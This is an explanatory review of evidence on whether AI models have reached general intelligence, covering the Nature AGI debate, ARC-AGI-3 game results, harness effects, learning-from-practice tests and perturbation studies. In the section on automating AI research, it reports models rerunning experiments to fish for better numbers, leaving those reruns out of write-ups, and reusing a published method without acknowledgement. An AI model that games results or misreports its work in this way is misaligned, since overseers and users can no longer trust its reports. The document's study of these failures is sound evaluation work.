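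Mitchell attributes the odd errors to how models learn. People are curious, have bodies, and care about the results of their actions, while a language model learns to predict text. The errors are weaker evidence for this explanation than for models' unevenness, because gaps in the training data could produce many of the same errors.

### The case that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that there is no sharp threshold, but think it is clear that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator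 does not.

They then reject several requirements that they think critics have tacitly added. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists these as perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design and superhuman ability. No person meets the first two. A general intelligence also does not need every ability found in nature. People count as generally intelligent even though they cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

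The positive evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment at their own university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at mathematical olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that frontier models have reached the first two, and that the third is irrelevant because few people reach it either. (Hassabis's Einstein Test would belong there.)

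The step from this evidence to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation. People judge a colleague to be intelligent without examining her brain. They watch her talk and solve problems, and intelligence best explains what they see. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

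Chen and colleagues answer each complaint about reliability. Models state falsehoods, but people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them with confidence. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The olympiad results count against the complaint that models only recombine patterns from their training and must therefore fail on truly new problems, since each year's problems are new. They also charge that critics respond to each success by moving their prediction of failure to just beyond what models can currently do.

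This charge is often fair. The Jacobian counterexample came only five months after the *Nature* article, and it contradicted the common view that AI couldn't solve problems needing novel insight. But dropping a test after a machine passes it is sometimes right. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and they were right to change their minds when a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion.

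The chess-master argument is less convincing. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up the board game Go, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess faster. A person's general intelligence should help predict how well they do at Go as well as chess. The comparison with human error has a similar weakness, because showing that people and models both make mistakes doesn't address how predictable those mistakes are. One commenter at Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict.

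### Replies in *Nature* and elsewhere

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus responded in *Nature* with a letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues weakened it to mean good performance on tests.

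Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition is about usefulness. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 for a book about systems that can learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. Handling novel problems was therefore only part of what the term meant early on, and an old definition isn't binding in any case.

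Quattrociocchi and colleagues' better argument comes from an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident verdict, even if the uncertainty was flagged in the input. The researchers conclude that people and models can give the same answers but judge in different ways. The 2025 experiment covered one task and older models, but it shows a difference in behaviour that a count of right answers would miss. They also played down AI proofs of open problems as fast search and recombination of known techniques, but they did so before the Jacobian result, which fast search alone is unlikely to explain.

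Other critics challenge the inference from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, give the right reply to anything typed into it, and no one would call the table intelligent. The table would be bigger than the visible universe, but his point is conceptual. If an unintelligent system can produce the behaviour, then how a system works is relevant evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* adds that the AI industry builds systems to produce the very language that people have always taken as a sign of thought, which makes that language weaker evidence of thought.

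Both points weaken the analogy with a colleague, whom nobody designed to seem clever, but they don't show that models work like look-up tables. No table that fits inside a computer could hold answers to all the problems that models now solve, including some that nobody had solved before.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that models are less mysterious than people, because engineers built them and know that they work by predicting tokens. On this view, token prediction already explains how models behave, so there is no need to invoke intelligence. To establish AGI, one would have to show that a system's mechanism alone can't fully account for what it does. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any program could pass this test, since every program does exactly what its mechanism makes it do. Saying that a model predicts tokens also doesn't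 explain why it predicts the right token in a proof and the wrong one for a six-fingered hand.

The definition in the *Nature* article also has problems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same week, objects that the argument moves from general intelligence to AGI as though they were the same. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but later reject the requirement of a body as an anthropocentric bias. If the standard is human tasks, controlling one's movements might well be one of them.

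### Necessary, sufficient or parochial?

A system that generalises as people do, but only on a narrow range of tasks, is not an AGI. Lake and Baroni's small network matched people at interpreting phrases in an invented language, but it could do nothing else.

People disagree about whether generalisation is enough for general intelligence, even when it comes with breadth. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old could learn any job but would lose points for general knowledge on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, suggested that a general intelligence must form new goals of its own in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers but only when asked. The comparison is useful for thinking about generalisation, because one can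 test how an oracle handles unfamiliar questions without settling whether it wants anything.

Whether an AI must generalise like a person depends on how strictly "like a person" is meant. As Wason's card task showed, the test should not demand human errors or perfect reliability. A more reasonable requirement is that a system handles unfamiliar cases about as well as people do across most kinds of human thinking, including cases where it has to learn something first. Chen and colleagues' own definition seems to commit them to this requirement. Learning a new colleague's filing system from two examples and noticing that a question makes no sense are both cognitive tasks that people can do. A system that fails most tasks of this kind does not meet the standard of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people can.

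So they and the critics probably disagree mainly about how common such failures are and how many of them "almost all" allows, though nobody has stated a number.

The remaining objection is that any human standard is too narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with subhuman ones, and to make surprising errors that few people would make, even in fields where it excels. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings. On this view, a mistake that a person wouldn't make is not in itself evidence against general intelligence, just as nobody would call people unintelligent for being fooled by optical illusions that don't fool some other animal.

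Defenders of the human standard have a few answers to the charge that it is biased towards humans. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do and leave open how it does it, so a system could reach the human level by any route. Maudlin does care about the route, but denies that this is bias. He would find the inference from behaviour to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien than for an AI, because the alien would presumably have evolved, as people did. The usual definitions of AGI also mention humans. Someone who finds that parochial can study intelligence under another name, but can't then claim that AI has reached the human level.

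Another option is to stop asking whether AI has reached the human level. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* describes a proposal, published in *Science* in 2026, to judge an AI system by whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. This makes sense for deciding whether to use a model for translation or for reading X-rays, where an average over ten faculties is little help. But generalisation still matters in roles that involve unforeseen situations, because nobody can list in advance everything the system will have to handle. Errors unlike a person's are also a practical problem in those roles. A supervisor knows from experience where a tired or inexperienced person is likely to slip, but has much less idea where to check a system that can solve a research problem and then miscount.

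## Can models learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people?

The best models can now learn unfamiliar short puzzle games as efficiently as people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed almost all of a private set of games that came without instructions, and it needed fewer actions than people on most levels. In March, every leading model had scored under 1% on the same test. The evidence is more mixed for tasks that take days and have no clear end point.

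The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test that Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In version 1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple puzzle might show blue cells floating in the first grid and lying along the bottom edge in the second, so the rule would be that blue cells fall. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

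Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but needs several steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced version 3, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to work on a version 1 puzzle and about 300 on a version 2 puzzle. Making language models bigger raised their version 1 scores only slightly, but teaching them to reason before answering raised the scores much more, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

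The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Such training could happen without anyone leaking a private puzzle. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The private puzzles would then be largely familiar to the model.

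### Games without rules or stated goals

ARC-AGI-3 was partly a response to that problem. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. A model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to format its replies. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to recreate a target pattern. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

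The foundation set up a small game studio to make these games. Its designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games in the finished test, 25 are public and the rest are private, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the foundation's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

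The foundation tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game could go into the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but a typical person would not necessarily solve all of them.

The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Those who gave up don't count, so on a hard level the baseline describes the better players. A model's score for the level is

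(human baseline / model's actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. (In practice, testers stop a model at five times the human median.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, and a player who never finishes the last level can't score above 10/15. The overall result is the average across games.

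Low scores on this scale are easy to misread. A model that completed the first level of every five-level game but took three times as many actions as people would score only 0.7%. A score near 100% is easier to interpret because it requires completing nearly every level at about human efficiency.

The score counts only actions in the game, not the model's training or how long it reasons between moves. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience of a new game a learner needs, given everything it already knows. Chollet's original ratio also penalises a learner for relevant knowledge it already has.

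### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models at launch | 0.50% |
| Before July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The other three models at launch were Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok-4.20 (0.10%). By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, but many other new models were still near the bottom. Being good at the grid puzzles in versions 1 and 2 evidently doesn't make a model good at the games in version 3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2, but 2.55% on version 3.

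ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the standard test, so they used a separate run in which they asked it to describe its thinking. They found three recurring kinds of failure.

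The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the task cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by step 4 that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions into a plan for recreating the target.

The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many other old ones, and wasted actions on controls that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 treated one game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks. This matches Armstrong's complaint that models don't notice when a situation fails to fit their concepts.

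Finally, a model could complete a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level could still be completed by acting on it. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run ended.

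Opus and GPT-5.5 had similarly low scores but failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but then kept listing alternatives instead of using it.

Astra did better at turning observations into rules it could use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra planned to make them. Other notes recorded where the controls were, what each did, and where the player was on a given turn. Earlier models also took notes, but less precise ones.

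In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus had needed such a check in ka59. These runs are less useful for comparing Astra with people, who had no such tools. ARC Prize also didn't test whether better notes caused the better play. Astra may have understood the games better and written better notes as a result.

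### How much of the score comes from the harness?

A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's inputs, memory and tools during a task. Astra got its 99.9% score with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it writes in its replies. The provider's version also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history so the model can keep using earlier work.

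OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve old problems in mathematics but did badly at simple-looking games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. Sol also finished all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model had got past the first.

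A harness can also give a model an unfair advantage if its designers build their own understanding of the games into it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another, Opus scored 0% with or without it. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games.

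The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking on earlier moves. The standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down before losing everything else. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions, and the skill would be useful in any job too long for a model's memory. But a model that fails because its notes are poor may still be a fast learner. With its memory intact, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the standard harness.

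The change of harness also makes the rise in scores over the summer look steeper than it was. The July scores presumably come from the standard harness, since ARC Prize didn't announce that it would report both kinds until it published Astra's results. If so, the best standard score rose from 30.16% in July to 62.7% in September, and the remaining 37 points came from the change of harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's 100% also used the provider's harness.

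### Actions and money

With OpenAI's harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline is the median for people who finished the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player but not necessarily the best. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they learned to finish the games, because they might have to explore much more.

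Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as a human tester, before bonuses. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The testers got $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 per game. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost exaggerates the gap, because the price OpenAI charges has to cover much more than electricity.

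ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned at launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes real situations difficult. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence about learning from little experience, the first part of the definition used here.

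### Learning from practice

People usually get better at a difficult board game after playing it ten times, but until recently language models didn't. The research group Epoch AI tests for this improvement with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part of the game used in the test. The model plays it repeatedly, can take notes, and is told that only the last few playthroughs count.

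Epoch AI found in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They took far more avoidable damage than an expert and rarely tried new decks of cards, even though they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment. A guide written by an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

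That changed within months. Astra's scores jumped in September, largely because it worked out how to exploit one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential. The best human player had exploited it too, so this was a legitimate discovery, but Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip most of the game's difficulties. A high score doesn't establish learning, since a model might play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's result when it has ten playthroughs with its result when it has only two. In October it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra playthroughs in one setting, and that other leading models had gained two or three.

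More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with humans is rough, as it rests on 13 people from the researchers' own networks. Epoch AI also measured these people's progress from their first two playthroughs, which the participants knew wouldn't count, and this may exaggerate how much they learned.

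### Research and paid work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent a new way of training a language model after pre-training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips each for this task. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

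On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain. Its technique slowed training, and after adjusting for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number. Fable described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its final write-up.

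Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study and were probably trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

This shows that the models couldn't yet do the work, but it is little evidence of whether people would learn it faster. The human result was a successful paper that Epoch AI selected afterwards. No group of researchers attempted the same task with the same computing budget. If one had, many of its members would presumably have failed too.

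*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July, took its research questions from two unpublished papers so that models could not have memorised the answers. It gave AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers they produced. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, never fundamentally changed course, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. Opus 4.7 had similar trouble in the games, where it kept acting on a theory that had stopped working.

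The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In a July 2026 update, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Fable 5, the model behind that month's Jacobian counterexample, still fell short on about five projects in six. However, the index mostly measures skill at existing kinds of work, so a model could improve its score by training on more such work without getting faster at learning.

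### Did developers train for the tests?

Sceptics of results like Astra's argue that companies do well on benchmarks by training towards them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. ARC-AGI-3 uses private games so that models can't memorise the answers, but a company could still generate thousands of games with hidden rules and reward a model for winning them quickly. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI did this.

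A system built for the foundation's competition can do well without being able to do much else. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, the research group Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that anyone can run offline.

But training towards the test can't explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two general settings, without further training, so the model already had abilities that the harness had prevented it from using. Scores were also rising on the Remote Labor Index, which includes work such as architectural drawing that practice on grid games wouldn't help much with.

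A sceptic could answer that companies also train models for commercial work, and that progress on many tests at once may just reflect many separate training efforts. Models trained this way would resemble Sutskever's student who practises for 10,000 hours. The objection has some force, but a model trained to pass a test has still learned something general if practice on invented games teaches it to explore, form a theory and check it. The important question is how far that skill extends beyond games of that kind.

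First results on a new test are the best evidence of how efficiently models learn unfamiliar tasks, because developers haven't had time to prepare. These results have been much weaker than later ones. Models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, though this was partly because of the harness, and they learned nothing from practice when Epoch AI introduced its board game. Astra's generation did better on a newer test, a collection of tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. When Hong and colleagues published it in October, Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. Their successors took the test in a later round, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

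## Do models still fail when a logical problem is reworded?

Yes, but most of the dramatic failures come from models released between 2023 and early 2025. In a large 2026 test by Meta researchers, surface changes lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a few percentage points on average, and typos and stray spaces lowered them more than rewording did. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so any conclusion about the newest models is partly inference.

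### Changing the surface of a question

A perturbation is a controlled change to a test question. Researchers keep the solution steps the same but change the names, numbers or wording, or add an irrelevant sentence. They measure how far accuracy falls and how much it varies between versions. The idea predates today's chatbots. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites CheckList, a 2020 method that includes changes that should not alter a model's prediction.

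Suppose the original question is how many stickers Mia has left if she starts with 12 and gives 5 to Tom, and a model answers each version ten times:

| Version | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 |
| Mia becomes Omar | 10 |
| 12 and 5 become 31 and 8 | 9 |
| Same question in other words | 8 |
| Added remark that three stickers are slightly torn | 3 |

The model averages 7.5 out of 10 on the four new versions, so accuracy falls by 25 points, and the best and worst versions are 70 points apart. Most of the errors come from the version with torn stickers, so the average alone wrongly makes the model look slightly unreliable on every version. The score of 8 may be due to chance, since a model that is right 90% of the time scores 8 or lower in about a quarter of ten-run tests.

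*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts reasoning failures into three kinds. Fundamental failures come from how developers build and train models, and they affect many tasks. Limitations affect a particular field, such as maths word problems. Robustness failures occur when a model that seemed competent fails after a minor change to the problem. The kinds overlap, and calling a failure fundamental is a claim about its cause that results from later models could disprove.

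### Facts that work in one direction

The survey's clearest example of a fundamental failure is the Reversal Curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

The cause is probably that models are trained to predict each word from the words before it. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but does little to make his name more likely after hers, because the model predicts his name before it sees hers. If the same sentence is in the prompt, the model can match the name in the question to the name in the sentence and copy the other one, so it doesn't need to have stored the fact in both directions.

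Song and colleagues report two findings that fit this explanation. BERT, an older model that learns by filling in blanks from the words on both sides, didn't have the problem, and training on reversed versions of sentences reduces it. They also cite an argument that larger models alone won't fix it, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. The studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, so it's unclear how often the newest models fail this way. A model with web search can often get around the problem by bringing the fact into its input.

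The reversal curse is better evidence about memory than about logic. People also find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, even though they understand "before" and "after".

In another 2023 experiment, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the usual assumptions of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so that 27 + 62 = 100. GPT-4 and other models did better than guessing but clearly worse than in ordinary arithmetic. The image models that miscounted legs and wheels in 2026 similarly fell back on the usual case. Given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though, that model would probably have little trouble with base 9.

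### Kiwis, inflation and school maths

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known perturbation test in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. In a further set, they added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer.

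| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The middle column is weak evidence of brittleness. GPT-4o hardly changed and o1-mini improved. Mirzadeh and colleagues originally found that the differences were statistically significant for nearly every model, but their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. A score of 87% on 100 questions is uncertain by six or seven points either way. Critics proposed a test that accounts for this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that under its assumptions the differences aren't significant.

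The fall in the last column is much too large for that objection to explain. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the Sunday kiwis are a bit small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text includes the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. He owes $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

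Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. School problems seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so using every number would usually give the right answer. Some of the questions also make it easy to mistake an irrelevant detail for a relevant one. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The plan doesn't affect the cost, but people normally mention such things for a reason, so I expect many people would hesitate.

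A later study looked inside a model to see where the mistake happens. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers of processing. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so they made their own. They found that the model works in four stages:

1. By layer 22 it has dropped the names and other details of the story.
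2. By layer 36 it has settled which operations to perform.
3. By layer 40 it has filled in the numbers.
4. By layer 80 it has computed the result.

They inferred the second stage by swapping internal signals between pairs of problems that differed by one operation and observing when the swap changed what the model did next. Irrelevant remarks disrupted this planning stage. The components responsible were a small set of attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its input. Strengthening some of these heads, without retraining, corrected about half of the failures.

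This makes it hard to say that the model only matches patterns. It follows an orderly procedure that mostly works, but one step is easily disrupted. The first stage may also explain why changing the names usually does less harm than changing the numbers, since the model drops the names before it starts calculating. However, Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and Qu and Gomes checked their findings on only two other models, both smaller and of similar age.

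Small models still do worse in some languages when a problem is altered. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Bengali test of seven small models, with 3 to 12 billion weights, in which adding irrelevant sentences lowered the scores of standard models by up to 41 points and those of reasoning models by 14 to 20. In the paper's own test of six open models on eight kinds of change, larger models such as GPT-OSS-120B were less affected than smaller ones.

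### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The strongest evidence that a trivial change can defeat a capable model comes from an even simpler problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, he has seven sisters. (The problem assumes that all the children have the same parents.)

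Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested many models on a logical problem first made public in May 2024. They gave the models four versions with different small numbers, at least 30 times each. Across 60 attempts per version, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. On average across the versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%.

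Random sampling can't plausibly explain scores of nearly 0 out of 60 and nearly 60 out of 60 from the same underlying ability. The models could also do the arithmetic. When Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls there were in total, which also equals M + 1, the models did well and the large swings in their scores disappeared. They could count Alice with her sisters when asked about all the girls, but often failed to when asked how many sisters her brother had. This resembles Fable's trouble with the zero-factorial joke.

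Contamination then made the test harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, answered all four versions correctly nearly every time. But it did badly on a closely related problem, involving both Alice and Bob, that was still unpublished when the model was released. Nezhurina and colleagues deliberately reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The model went from scoring near zero on that problem to doing very well, but still failed the related one.

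Reasoning models did better, but not reliably. On a version of the problem about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, compared with 97% on a standard set of competition problems. A smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 94% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends version and two harder ones, and their scores varied little. Contamination could also explain some of these two models' results.

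The models tested date from early 2025 at the latest, and the test uses only a few templates. It shows that models in 2024 could score well on benchmarks despite a basic weakness, but not that this is still true.

### Puzzles that need thousands of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), which shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which the Apple researchers took as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning.

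Alex Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. The solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi would exceed that limit even at two tokens per move. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because no sequence of crossings obeys the rules with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The scoring still counted the lack of a solution as a failure. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the Hanoi moves, models could write one.

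These objections rule out the largest puzzles as evidence, but models also failed the 10-disc puzzle, whose solution fits within the budget. That failure may not reflect poor reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 1,023 in a row. A person writing out the moves by hand would probably do worse.

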